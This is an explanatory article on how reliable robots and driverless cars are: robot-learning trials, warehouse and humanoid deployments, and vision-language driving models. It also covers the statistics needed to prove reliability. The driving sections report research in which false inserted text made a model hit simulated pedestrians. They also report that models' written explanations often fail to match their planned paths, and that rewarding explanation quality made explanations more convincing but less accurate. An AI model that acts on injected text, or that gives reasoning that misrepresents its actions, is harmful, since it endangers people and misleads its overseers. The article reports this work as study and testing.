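The clearest example is π0.7 folding shirts with a pair of industrial arms. The company had recorded laundry folding mostly on smaller, lighter arms and never on these industrial ones. π0.7 succeeded 80 percent of the time, compared with 80.6 percent for ten of the company's most experienced human operators, who were steering the same arms through this task for the first time. π0.7 also gripped the cloth from straight above, while people had usually tilted the smaller robot's gripper, so it wasn't simply copying the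 recorded movements.

Ai and colleagues also tested whether π0.7 ignored instructions in familiar scenes, as some models did on altered versions of LIBERO. They told it to put dishes in the rubbish and rubbish in the dish bin, the opposite of its training, and it did far better than earlier models. Another task was to move food from the microwave to the fridge, when all the recordings showed food going from the fridge to the microwave. This was harder, and the robot needed a second model to generate pictures of how each step should look when finished.

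Unfamiliar appliances are another obstacle in real homes. π0.7 could not cook a sweet potato in an air fryer when only told to do it, but it could when a person talked it through the steps. The researchers then used those spoken steps to train a higher-level policy to give the instructions, and the robot did roughly as well with this policy as with the person. Nobody had recorded a demonstration of this task by steering a robot through it, although similar appliances appeared in videos of people and in outside datasets.

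Ai and colleagues acknowledge that with so much training data, it is hard to be sure any task is really new. They found that removing the most varied fifth of the robot data hurt performance on new tasks much more than removing a random fifth.

Physical Intelligence and Figure chose their own tasks and ran their own trials. Two contests launched in 2025 make testing more independent. In RoboArena, evaluators at several universities set up any task they like on the same type of robot arm, run two policies without knowing which is which, and record which did better. The resulting ranking can show which policy is better, but not whether it is good enough to use in a kitchen. RoboChallenge gives developers remote access to real robots and a fixed set of 30 tabletop tasks. It measures success rates, but developers can train on recordings of those tasks first. Neither contest repeats Figure's experiment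 of taking a robot into dozens of homes it had not seen.

### Why warehouse robots are more reliable

Roboticists estimate that warehouse picking is over 99 percent reliable. This is partly because the surroundings are arranged around the robot. Amazon's Vulcan, for example, is a robot arm that takes items out of storage pods and stows others in compartments. Its base is fixed, it can shift only slightly sideways and up or down, and people stay out of its work area. The shelves have a standard design, and the camera is in nearly the same position relative to them every time.

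The items still vary widely, from books and bottles to bags of Skittles, so Vulcan has to adjust its grip. But picking up an item and putting it down is a short task, and nothing needs folding or assembling. In the formula for the success rate in use, the warehouse keeps *p*<sub>use</sub>(*s*) high for situations where *q*(*s*) is also high. Families won't rebuild their living rooms to achieve this for a robot.

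Vulcan can also call a person when it meets an item it can't handle. This makes a 99 percent success rate much more acceptable, provided the robot recognises the difficult item before damaging it. Boston Dynamics' Stretch, which unloads heavy boxes from containers, needs an employee to bring it into position but then works by itself.

Towel folding allows a rough comparison between workplaces and homes. DYNA Robotics reports that its robot folded more than 850 napkins in a 24-hour run, with 99.4 percent success and no human intervention. It then folded over 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99 percent passed a quality check. The estimate for Figure's robots in unfamiliar homes was about 89 percent per towel. A commercial laundry handles large numbers of nearly identical towels, whereas the towels in Figure's test varied in size and thickness and the folding surfaces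 varied in height and friction. The setting does not explain all of the difference, because Figure's robots also had to get each towel into a basket within a time limit.

Physical Intelligence's results with clothes show the same effect of variety. The company reported 95 percent success on T-shirts and shorts but 75 percent on harder items such as jeans.

### Humanoids in factories

Factories are as orderly as warehouses, so they are a natural first workplace for humanoids. In November 2025, Figure reported that its robots at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, had run for more than 1,250 hours and loaded over 90,000 sheet-metal parts, an average of about 72 an hour on one repeated job. These totals are good evidence of sustained use, but we can't tell from them alone how often workers had to step in.

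The Chinese battery maker CATL uses humanoids to plug connectors into battery packs and claims 99 percent reliability at human speed. Rivière and Denain consider this notable because the connectors hang on flexible cables that twist and sag. If the claim is right, CATL has done better with cables than most laboratories. However, its robots handle the same few connectors in the same place all day, so the result does not show how well they would handle cables in an unfamiliar home or workplace.

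Other companies have published output figures but little about failures. Physical Intelligence's π0.6 packed 165 items an hour in a warehouse, according to a company account reported in RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026). Tencent Technology mentions that Figure's Helix 02 ran autonomously for 200 hours on a logistics task.

All of these figures come from the companies, and they measure different things (output, reliability and running time). A buyer would need all three, along with the interventions that Ando wants every study to report.

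Robots also still need specific training for most workplaces. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announced a service that lets developers adapt the company's latest model to their application by uploading recordings from their own robots. The company says that starting from a general model greatly reduces the data and effort required, but a warehouse manager still can't expect to unpack a robot and have it start work without this training.

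### The people behind the robots

Weave Robotics uses Physical Intelligence's models in robots that fold laundry in laundromats and homes. When a robot has trouble, a remote specialist from Weave can intervene. In its account for Physical Intelligence, Weave treats the number of interventions as one measure of progress. RoboHorizon reports that the robot at Sea Breeze Cleaners ran autonomously 92 percent of the time.

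A robot that works autonomously 92 percent of the time needs a person's help for about 38 minutes of an eight-hour day. One person could look after at most 12 such robots, and fewer in practice because two robots will sometimes need help at once. This can still make sense as a business, because the customer gets folded clothes whether or not someone helped. In Figure's test, however, a trial would have counted as a failure if a person had stepped in for safety. The 92 percent autonomy rate and the 56 percent success rate therefore can't be compared directly.

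Loki Robotics says that its cleaning robots have worked eight-hour shifts on campuses and in offices for more than six months, but that they too needed a person to operate them remotely in many unusual situations. Rivière and Denain estimate that the robots are about ten times slower than a person at taking out the trash.

Remote operation is more awkward in a private home than in a warehouse. The company 1X sells its humanoid Neo for $20,000, or $500 a month. It has shown Neo watering plants, but Rivière and Denain judged that the robot was probably not acting autonomously. If a remote operator did the watering, a stranger would see inside the owner's house through the robot's cameras, and the company would have to pay the operator's wages. Help is cheaper and less intrusive in a warehouse, because staff are already in the building and the robot is handling the company's own goods.

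### The dispute over humanoids

Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the company that makes Roomba vacuum cleaners, is one of the best-known critics of humanoid robots. In a September 2025 essay, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he argued that companies were trying to teach hand skills mainly from video, although human hands rely heavily on touch and nobody has comparable touch data. He also warned that full-sized walking robots are dangerous to stand near because they can fall with a lot of energy. He expects useful robots in the future to have wheels and specialised grippers, even if people still call them humanoids.

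Figure's results count against the strongest version of the first argument. Learning from recordings of people raised the number of completed chores from 35 to 237, so robots can clearly learn something from such recordings that carries over to their own hands. But toys, towels and bedding can be handled with a clumsy grip, so keys, buttons and small plugs would be a better test of Brooks's claim. Physical Intelligence's robot used a key without a sense of touch, but it was unreliable at such tasks and roughly five times slower than a person with the key.

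The evidence from workplaces favours Brooks's view on the shape of robots. The most reliable machines there are arms and wheeled platforms, and Rivière and Denain found that a humanoid is rarely the best choice for industrial work. They think humanoids have an advantage in homes, where they fit into spaces built for people. Figure's humanoids squeezed between beds and walls, which a wide wheeled base might not manage. But Physical Intelligence's wheeled robots have also made beds in homes they had never seen, so legs are not essential for that chore. No published test has yet compared the two kinds of robot on the same chores in the same homes.

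## Can vision-language models drive, or only describe driving?

Robot makers start from large pretrained models partly because internet images and text cover far more objects than any robot dataset. Carmakers have the same reason to try vision-language models (VLMs). A fleet may never have recorded a horse loose on a motorway, but a VLM's training data probably include pictures of something similar. Several VLM-based systems can now drive in simulators, and NVIDIA has tested one on city streets. However, the explanations these systems write are often a poor guide to what the car does.

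### Ways to use a VLM in a vehicle

The simplest use of a vision-language model is answering questions. An engineer shows the model a recorded scene and asks what should make the car slow down. The answers help with debugging and searching recordings, but they don't control the car.

A VLM can also guide a separate planner by outputting a decision such as "yield" or "change lanes", which NVIDIA calls a meta-action. The planner then computes the exact path.

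Companies also use VLMs to label training data, because people are slow at explaining why a driver braked in thousands of clips. Labels from NVIDIA's Alpamayo 2 Super scored 0.652 for similarity to experts' labels on 8,000 clips, against 0.450 for a general VLM of about the same size. People still need to check such labels. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to mark which objects affected a car's motion, and human reviewers had to correct 46 percent of 3,189 scenes.

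Finally, the model can produce the path itself, which makes it a vision-language-action model (VLA).

Waymo's commercial cars use a VLM as one part of a larger system. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a fast encoder that merges camera, lidar and radar data for quick reactions, and a slower VLM, trained using Google's Gemini, that interprets complex scenes from camera images. A 2026 Waymo presentation shows another network that combines their outputs and produces driving actions. Waymo's earlier EMMA was a single model that went from camera images to a path, but Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* describes it as a research prototype not ready for commercial use. Waymo's fleet is good evidence that a VLM can be part of a working driverless car, but the fleet's safety record can't show how much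 the VLM contributes because it covers the whole system.

### From camera image to path

NVIDIA publishes its Alpamayo models, so outsiders can see how they work. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) explains the design in most detail. The latest large version, Alpamayo 2 Super, keeps the same two main parts, a VLM with 32 billion parameters and a smaller network with 2 billion that produces the path. The process has five steps:

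1. An encoder converts recent camera images into tokens, which are lists of numbers that the VLM can process. In Alpamayo-R1, an image of 448 by 280 pixels becomes 160 tokens. The car's recent motion and any route instructions become tokens too.
2. The VLM writes a short explanation that links a cause to a decision, for example that the car should move right to clear a construction barrier.
3. The smaller network receives the VLM's internal results for the images, the motion and the explanation. It starts with random numbers and refines them in 5 to 10 rounds into 64 pairs of values, one pair for each tenth of a second. Each pair gives an acceleration *a* and a curvature *κ*, which is how sharply the path bends.
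4. Equations of motion turn these pairs into positions. The speed changes by 0.1 × *a* at each step, and the car's heading changes by about 0.1 × *κ* × speed. A car that brakes at 2 metres per second squared from 10 metres per second is therefore doing 9.8 after one step.
5. A conventional controller steers and brakes to follow the path, and the process begins again with new images.

The network in step 3 receives the images as well as the explanation, so it can compute a path from the images alone, regardless of the explanation.

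### Why open-loop scores mislead

The usual open-loop score for driving is the average distance between the model's planned path and the path a human driver took in a recording. Researchers have often computed it on nuScenes, a collection of driving recordings from Boston and Singapore. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023) showed that a network could match the best scores on nuScenes using only the car's own speed and past motion, without camera images.

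One cause was unbalanced recordings. If most of them show a car keeping its speed and lane, a network can score well by continuing the current motion, like the policy that repeats its last action at a red light.

The score also treats all errors of the same size alike, so passing half a metre too close to a cyclist counts the same as stopping half a metre early at an empty junction. Recorded traffic can't react to the test car. In NVIDIA's example, the test car changes lanes while the vehicle beside it continues along its recorded path, although a real driver might have responded.

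Some reported scores are more lenient still. NVIDIA's figure for Alpamayo 2 Super, 0.911 metres over 6.4 seconds, is the error of whichever of six predicted paths came closest to the recording. A car has to choose one path without knowing which will prove closest. For a small version of Alpamayo-R1, the closest of six paths was off by 0.8 to 1 metre on average, while the most likely path was off by 2.1 metres.

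Two methods with similar open-loop error can drive very differently. NVIDIA compared the refinement method in step 3 with an alternative that outputs the path one token at a time. Refinement lowered the open-loop error by only 5 percent, but in a closed-loop simulator the car went 1.27 kilometres between incidents that were its own fault, compared with 0.59 kilometres for the alternative.

Closed-loop results are still far from what a driverless car needs. Alpamayo 2 Super scored 1.50 ± 0.13 on 913 scenes reconstructed from real drives, compared with 1.37 ± 0.10 for its predecessor, a difference within the margin of error. *Alpamayo-R1* defines this score as the average number of kilometres the car drives before it leaves the road or comes too close to other traffic. A car that did either every 1.5 kilometres would be unusable, but NVIDIA chose difficult scenes, so ordinary driving should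 go better.

Bench2Drive, another closed-loop test, runs entirely in a simulator called CARLA. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey, lists driving scores of 85.94 for a model called SimLingo and 77.74 for another called ORION, which had a success rate of 54.62 percent. ORION's success in CARLA, which also generated its training data, evidently did not carry over to real streets. When Chembu and colleagues tested it on nuScenes, its path error of 8.1 metres over three seconds was the largest of 13 models.

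### Plausible answers without a picture

A VLM that advises a planner or labels data has to base its answers on the scene in front of the car. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) tested whether VLMs do this. Its benchmark, DriveBench, has 19,200 frames and 20,498 question-answer pairs covering perception, prediction, planning and explanation. The researchers asked the questions in 17 settings, including clean images, corrupted images and no images.

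The vision-language models often gave plausible answers even when the images were badly corrupted or missing, because general knowledge and clues in the question were enough. For example, someone who has never seen the picture could sensibly answer that a car should "slow down and be ready to stop" for a pedestrian at a crossing. That answer may be correct, so a high score on such questions does not show that the model can detect the pedestrian.

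Tests from 2026 had more mixed results. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested three driving VLAs in more than 400 cases, using image-editing software to remove the object that a model's explanation had named as important. The new explanations consistently omitted the object, so the text did depend on the images.

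Recognising an object is easier than working out whether it matters. Chembu and colleagues describe a car approaching a green light, with a pedestrian standing beside the crossing and another car parked on the shoulder. The light affects the moving car now, the pedestrian could affect it in a moment, and the parked car is irrelevant. The researchers wrote 7,285 questions about such differences in real scenes. The best of 13 models answered 70.6 percent correctly, compared with 45.8 percent for random guessing, and four models did worse than guessing. Formatting may partly explain the low scores, because the researchers counted any answer their software could not read as wrong.

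Training a VLM to drive seems to weaken this understanding. General VLMs scored 18 percentage points higher on average than the driving models. Alpamayo-1.5 answered 36.9 percent of questions correctly, while the general model it was built from answered 70.6 percent. Another driving model, OpenREAD, scored only 2.3 points below its starting model, so a large loss is not inevitable. Chembu and colleagues attribute the difference to what each developer rewarded during reinforcement learning. The loss was smallest when the reward scored answers separately from the driving path.

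How well a model answered questions also had little relation to how accurately it predicted paths. Across the 13 models, the correlation between the share of correct answers and path error was only −0.1. UniDrive-VLA, which had the most accurate paths, ranked seventh on the questions. The comparison was open-loop, so it shares the weaknesses of those tests, but it does not support the idea that a model that describes a scene well will drive through it well.

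### Does the written reasoning match the path?

A model's explanation can fail by contradicting the path it plans, or by agreeing with the path but having no influence on it, like a passenger who comments on the driver's decisions. Researchers can detect contradictions by comparing the text with the path, but to test for influence, they have to change the text and see whether the path changes.

Manalu and colleagues tested four models by keeping the images the same, editing the explanation and measuring how far the planned path moved. They subtracted from each result the movement that harmless rewording caused. For comparison, they blanked the cameras. AutoVLA and ORION are research models from outside NVIDIA.

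| Average movement of the path (metres) | Explanation deleted | Decision changed | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.45 | 0.20 | 2.37 |
| ORION | 0.18 | −0.02 | 2.41 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.005 | 0.64 | 3.28 |

All four models relied mainly on the images. AutoVLA and ORION reacted more to missing text than to text with a different meaning. Alpamayo-1.5 did respond to meaning, and changing the decision in its text moved its path about a fifth as far as blanking the cameras did. But deleting its explanation moved the path no more than rewording it did, which suggests that the explanations added little to what the images already supplied.

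The researchers also checked scenes in which the unedited explanation named a direction. AutoVLA's path ended on the stated side in 187 of 202 scenes, while Alpamayo-1.5's did so in only 71 of 155, slightly worse than a coin toss. The comparison may be unfair to Alpamayo because its explanations include small nudges within a lane, and a bend in the road can easily put the end of the path on the other side. AutoVLA also receives driving instructions, which could determine both the direction it states and the direction it turns.

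*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment in CARLA. ORION's explanations agreed with its changes of speed in 74 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the scene and distance. Inserting an explanation that had accompanied braking shortened the planned path by 0.44 metres on average. Shuffling the words of that explanation into nonsense still shortened the path by 0.43 metres, and repeating the single word "depicts" shortened it by 0.85 metres. ORION's text and path agreed because both responded to the same images, and the meaning of the text contributed little to that agreement.

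Alpamayo-1.5 behaved very differently. When the researchers inserted text describing a stopped car while the road was empty, the vehicle travelled 20.1 metres less than normal over 5.9 seconds. They then placed obstacles in the simulated road and inserted text stating that it was clear. The vehicle hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and one in the middle of the lane in three of four, but it always stopped for a car blocking the lane. Without the false text, it stopped for every obstacle.

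Alpamayo had not trained on CARLA's artificial images, which probably made the text more influential, so Nguyen and colleagues treat these effects as an upper limit. The experiment still leaves designers with a dilemma. An error in the explanation can cause a crash if the explanation influences the path, but engineers learn little from reading an explanation that has no influence.

Training can improve the agreement between text and path. When NVIDIA rewarded Alpamayo-R1 only for the quality of its explanations, another model's rating of them rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but the agreement score fell from 0.62 to 0.53. The explanations became more convincing but described the car's behaviour less accurately. Adding a reward for agreement raised the agreement score to 0.85 and reduced the path error.

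However, a model's driving can improve without its explanations improving. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) compared 200 responses from Alpamayo models before and after reinforcement learning. The planned paths often improved even where the explanation stayed the same or got worse.

Another option is to compare the text and path while the car is driving and reject any mismatch. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) points out that this is hard because the text usually refers to things in the scene, such as "the cyclist ahead", while the path is a list of coordinates. So software first has to work out what the path means for that cyclist.

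### What the delay costs

Alpamayo-R1 takes 99 milliseconds from receiving images to producing a path. A car travelling at 15 metres per second covers about 1.5 metres in that time, which is tolerable. Keeping the delay this short limits the size of the model and the length of its explanations, because the VLM produces text one token at a time.

Images also add to the computation. Seven cameras with four frames each would produce 4,480 tokens at Alpamayo-R1's standard rate per image. *Alpamayo-R1* reports that more efficient encoders can reduce this by up to a factor of 20 without making the planned paths noticeably worse.

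Alpamayo 2 Super has more than three times as many parameters as the previous version. NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* recommends it as an offline teacher, with developers using its outputs to train smaller models for the car. In November 2026, NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* described models that fit on a vehicle's own computer. Leiphone's *英伟达博客发声：她不一样，她懂显卡 ( bushi )，她懂端到端！* reports that one of them, Alpamayo 2 Edge, improved closed-loop performance by 48.9 percent. A percentage gain alone does not show how often the car still fails.

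Waymo's design avoids some of the delay by leaving quick reactions to the fast encoder. This helps if a child runs into the road, but the car may still have to wait for the VLM when only the VLM can interpret the danger.

### Do VLMs help in rare situations?

The best evidence that written reasoning helps comes from NVIDIA's comparison of Alpamayo-R1 with a version trained to output only paths. Both started from the same model and received the same route information. Reasoning reduced the open-loop error by 4.8 percent in ordinary scenes and about 12 percent in difficult ones, as one would expect if general knowledge helps most with unusual events.

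The closed-loop evidence is weaker. In 75 difficult simulated scenes, the car left the road 17 percent of the time without reasoning and 11 percent with it, a worthwhile improvement if it holds up. NVIDIA also reports a 25 percent reduction in close encounters, but the rate fell only from 4 to 3 percent, a difference of less than one scene. The average distance between incidents that were the car's fault hardly changed, from 0.86 kilometres without reasoning to 0.87 with it.

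General models seem to have useful knowledge of rare scenes. On NVIDIA's own benchmark for reasoning about such scenes, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.502 and NVIDIA's driving model, Alpamayo 2 Super, scored 0.433. Since GPT-5.5 has no special training for driving, this result supports the case for VLMs, but it also suggests that the driving models have not absorbed all the useful knowledge in general models.

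Foutter and colleagues used an AI image generator to add rare hazards to 66 real scenes, such as a fire on the road, a vehicle driving the wrong way or a falling cyclist. Alpamayo-1.5's explanation responded appropriately to the hazard in 16.9 percent of cases, and its path did in 15.4 percent. Only 4.6 percent of cases had both an appropriate path and an appropriate explanation that gave the right reason for it. In one scene, the explanation was that the car would yield to the cyclist, but the planned path had the car steer without slowing down.

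The paper's own model, trained to keep its explanations consistent with both the scene and the path, reached 7.6 percent. That is five scenes compared with three, so the improvement could be chance. The low scores may partly reflect the artificial images, which none of the models had seen in training, and another AI model did the grading. Even so, the models missed most of the dangers, which were obvious and of the kind VLMs are supposed to help with.

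Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's head of onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the best AI models still hallucinate, and that relying on a single end-to-end system adds risk. Waymo has a commercial interest in this argument because its rivals are betting on simpler systems, but the CARLA crashes support it. In those crashes, a false statement that the road was clear made Alpamayo-1.5 hit a pedestrian it would otherwise have stopped for. A car with lidar and a separate fast encoder has other ways to detect that pedestrian.

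## How much evidence does each further step in reliability take?

NVIDIA's 75 difficult scenes were too few to show whether written reasoning prevents close encounters. Testing a better machine takes even more trials because it fails less often. Engineers often express reliability in nines, where 90 percent success is one nine, 99 percent is two and 99.9 percent is three. Each added nine cuts the failure rate to a tenth, so proving it takes about ten times as many trials.

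### From single actions to whole jobs

Figure's four-minute dishwasher run consisted of 61 actions. If each action succeeds independently with probability *p*, all *n* actions succeed with probability *p*<sup>*n*</sup>. At 99 percent per action, the robot would finish the job 54 percent of the time (0.99<sup>61</sup> ≈ 0.54). To finish 95 percent of the time, it would need about 99.92 percent per action (0.95<sup>1/61</sup> ≈ 0.9992).

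A robot that can correct its mistakes doesn't need to be as reliable on the first try. If *p* is the chance that an action succeeds at first and *r* is the chance that the robot notices and corrects a failure, each action eventually succeeds with probability *p* + (1 − *p*)*r*. With *p* at 99 percent and *r* at 90 percent, the success rate is 99.9 percent per action and 94 percent for the whole job. Recovering from nine errors in ten helps as much as making a tenth as many errors. But the robot can't undo a broken glass, and a second attempt may fail for the same reason as the first. Figure credits its run with "implicit error recovery" but doesn't give the number of attempts, so *r* is unknown.

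Because real failures cluster, a robot that succeeds at 99 percent of its actions on average but fails mostly in dark kitchens will finish more than 54 percent of its jobs overall, and a far smaller share in dark kitchens.

Errors can also carry over from one job to the next. In *Habilis-β* (2026), the company Tommoro Robotics had a humanoid repeat a logistics task for an hour, with staff resetting the scene only when the robot could not continue. Tommoro's own model completed 124 tasks and needed help about 26 times, running for 137 seconds on average between interventions. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 completed 19 tasks and averaged 46 seconds between interventions. Tommoro also found in early experiments that models with high success rates in single trials could get worse quickly when repeating the task.

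### What a run without failures proves

If a robot fails at a rate *f*, its chance of getting through *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 5 percent gives

*f* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> ≈ 3/*n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. A robot with a higher failure rate would have less than a one-in-twenty chance of a clean run. Statisticians call this the rule of three: with no failures in *n* trials, the failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95 percent confidence. The exact limit is 13.9 percent after 20 clean trials and 5.8 percent after 50, according to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning.

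The table applies the exact formula to a job like Figure's, with 61 actions and four minutes per trial.

| Success rate to prove | Success needed per action | Trials without a failure | Testing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.83% | 29 | 2 hours |
| 99% | 99.984% | 299 | 20 hours |
| 99.9% | 99.9984% | 2,995 | 200 hours |
| 99.99% | 99.99984% | 29,956 | 2,000 hours |

These are minimums. A single failure along the way raises the requirement for 99 percent from 299 trials to 473.

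### Why twenty trials say so little

Suppose a robot succeeds in 19 of 20 trials. Its estimated success rate is 95 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 75 to 99.9 percent. A robot with a true rate of 75 percent would succeed in at least 19 of 20 trials about 2.4 percent of the time, and one with a true rate of 99.9 percent would fail at least once about 2 percent of the time. So we can't tell from this result whether the robot fails one job in four or one in a thousand.

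Many robot papers rely on even fewer trials. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) examined 113 papers on methods for robot hands, 89 of which included experiments on real robots. Nineteen of those never state how many trials they ran. Among the 39 papers that clearly report the number of trials per condition, the most common number was 10. According to *RoboLab* (2026), the margin of error for a robot that succeeds half the time is about 30 percentage points either way with 10 trials and about 10 points with 100.

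Comparing two policies takes even more trials. *Physical AI* calculates that an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between 60 and 70 percent success rates takes about 356 trials of each policy. Researchers can save trials by running both policies from the same starting arrangements. They can also score partial progress, so that a robot that nearly finishes counts for more than one that never moves, though these graded scores don't show how often a robot finishes the job. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) combines graded scores with a test that can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* reports a difference that needed 80 trials to detect with pass-or-fail scores but only 18 with graded ones.

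Extra trials in the same place also don't prove much about other places. Figure ran 420 trials in 30 homes. If success depends heavily on the home, the evidence about a thirty-first home is closer to 30 observations than to 420.

### Where the 275 million miles come from

For cars, the failures that matter most are deaths, and these are extremely rare per mile. In 2013, 32,719 people died on US roads, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a study for the research organisation RAND, asked how far driverless cars would have to go without a death to show that their rate was no higher. They treated each mile as a trial with failure rate *F* = 1.09 × 10<sup>−8</sup>. For 95 percent confidence,

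*n* = ln(1 − 0.95) / ln(1 − *F*) ≈ 2.996 / (1.09 × 10<sup>−8</sup>) ≈ 275 million miles.

This calculation also uses the rule of three. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover the required distance. If one death occurred, the required distance would rise to about 435 million miles by the same method.

Driving 275 million miles without a death would show only that driverless cars are probably no worse than human drivers, though people sometimes quote the figure as the distance needed to show that they are safer. Other aims and less severe events require very different distances.

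| Aim, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| Show the rate is no higher, with no events | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Measure a rate equal to the human one to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show the rate is 20% lower, with 80% power | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

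The figure in the last row depends strongly on how much better the cars are. Kalra and Paddock calculate that showing a reduction in deaths of only 5 percent would take 215 billion miles.

### How much of the long tail is still unseen?

A failure count doesn't show whether the next failure will be a familiar one. The Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and developed with Alan Turing, addresses this with

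chance that the next event is of a new kind ≈ *f*<sub>1</sub> / *n*,

where *n* is the number of events so far and *f*<sub>1</sub> is the number of kinds seen exactly once.

If a company's delivery robots have needed 200 interventions with 60 different causes, and 30 of those causes have come up only once, the chance that the next intervention has a new cause is about 30/200, or 15 percent. This estimate treats each of the 200 interventions in turn as if it were the next one. Its cause would be new only if none of the other 199 shared it, which is true of 30 of the 200. Dividing by the 60 causes instead would give 50 percent, which is far too high.

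The estimate assumes that the robots keep working in the same mix of situations, so it is of little use for a new city. It also depends on how finely engineers divide situations into kinds. "Blocked path" might count as one kind or fifty. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) examined this with recordings from wearable motion sensors. Dividing the recordings by activity gave 14 kinds, and adding the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement gave 78. With still finer divisions, about 95 percent of expected use fell into kinds with fewer than five recorded examples. A company could therefore get almost any estimate it wanted from its own log unless it fixed the kinds in advance. A sensible rule would be to separate situations only where the machine has to act differently.

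Pal and colleagues also show that thinly covered situations limit overall success. If 5 percent of a robot's jobs involve such situations and it succeeds at 60 percent of those, its overall success rate can't exceed 98 percent, even if it never fails at anything else.

### Koopman's heavy-tail argument

Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon professor who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, argues that developers cannot rely on driving and fixing failures as they occur. His *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018) compares two imaginary fleets that both meet a dangerous surprise once every million miles. Each fleet drives a billion miles, and its engineers fix every kind of surprise they see. The last row of the table adds the Good–Turing estimate to Koopman's figures.

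| | 100 kinds of surprise | 100,000 kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Each kind occurs once every | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Surprises during the test | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Kinds seen | Practically all, about 10 times each | About 1 percent, nearly all once |
| Miles between surprises after the fixes | Very many, if the fixes work | 1.01 million |
| Chance that the next surprise is new, before fixes | Almost 0 | About 99 percent |

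Both fleets have the same failure rate at first, but a billion miles of testing and repair barely improves the fleet on the right. Counting the kinds of surprise seen only once would show the difference long before the failure rate did. Koopman assumed his figures for illustration, and there seems to be no public log of robotaxi surprises, sorted by kind, that would show which of the two fleets real robotaxi fleets resemble.

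The argument also assumes that fixing one kind does nothing for the others, and the evidence is mixed. Extra training on altered LIBERO scenes taught π0.5 to avoid obstacles even in tasks where it had not practised doing so, but similar training did not improve another model's average score on a different set of changes. A cautious general response, such as slowing down, could cover thousands of kinds at once if the car recognises that something is odd.

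In his more recent essay *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman puts more weight on unusual combinations of ordinary things. For example, a pedestrian resting a hand on a stop sign's post looks like a road worker holding up a stop sign, but the car has to behave differently. He thinks it will take at least a decade to catch enough such cases, if it is possible at all, and that companies have in effect conceded this by relying on remote assistance. His argument is strong for driving with no human help but weaker as an explanation of failures. He counts anything under-represented in the training data as an edge case and treats any mistake without an equipment fault as proof of one, so no mistake could count against his theory.

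### Does every nine take the same work?

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, described progress as a "march of nines" in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. "Every single nine is the same amount of work," he said. He had taken a perfect ride in an early Waymo car around 2014 and thought the technology was very close. By the exact formula, one perfect ride rules out only failure rates above 95 percent. He recalled that Tesla got through two or three nines in about five years, but he wasn't sure how many.

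The claim is hard to test because Karpathy did not define a failure or a unit of work, and no public data set records the effort behind successive nines. Scores on LIBERO, a simulated test, offer a rough comparison. OpenVLA succeeded 76.5 percent of the time and its successor OpenVLA-OFT 97.1 percent, which cut failures by a factor of eight. The best later model reached 98.9 percent, which cut them again by a factor of less than three. Gains have slowed, but nobody knows how much work each one took, and progress on a nearly solved simulated test may not resemble progress on the road.

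Koopman's imaginary fleets allow a cleaner test. Suppose each kind of surprise is fixed after one sighting, and let *L* be the average number of miles between sightings of a given kind. After *m* miles, the share of surprises still unfixed is about *e*<sup>−*m*/*L*</sup>, which falls by a factor of ten every 2.3*L* miles. Each further nine of reliability then takes the same distance, as Karpathy's claim would suggest. But that distance is 230 million miles for the fleet with 100 kinds of surprise and 230 billion for the one with 100,000.

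In the real world, some kinds of surprise are more common than others. Engineers meet and fix the common ones first, so each added nine of reliability (such as going from 99% to 99.9%) takes more miles than the one before. The work per nine could still stay constant if the fleet grew fast enough, or if each fix covered more and more kinds of surprise. However easy a nine is to achieve, proving it by counting failures takes ten times as many trials as proving the previous one.

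### New software and old evidence

All these calculations assume the machine doesn't change during the test. Kalra and Paddock's fleet of 100 cars would drive about 1.8 million miles a month. If the fleet received new software every month and only miles driven on the current release counted, a month without a death would rule out only rates above about 164 deaths per 100 million miles, or 150 times the human rate.

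Discarding all earlier evidence would be too strict, because most of a car's behaviour usually stays the same after an update, but it is hard to know which part. Retraining a neural network adjusts numbers that it uses in many situations, so a fix for one situation can change its output in another. A Waymo release changed how the company's cars behaved near school buses. A fleet's total record is an average over many releases, so if a recent release made the cars slightly worse, it could take many millions of miles for the record to show it.

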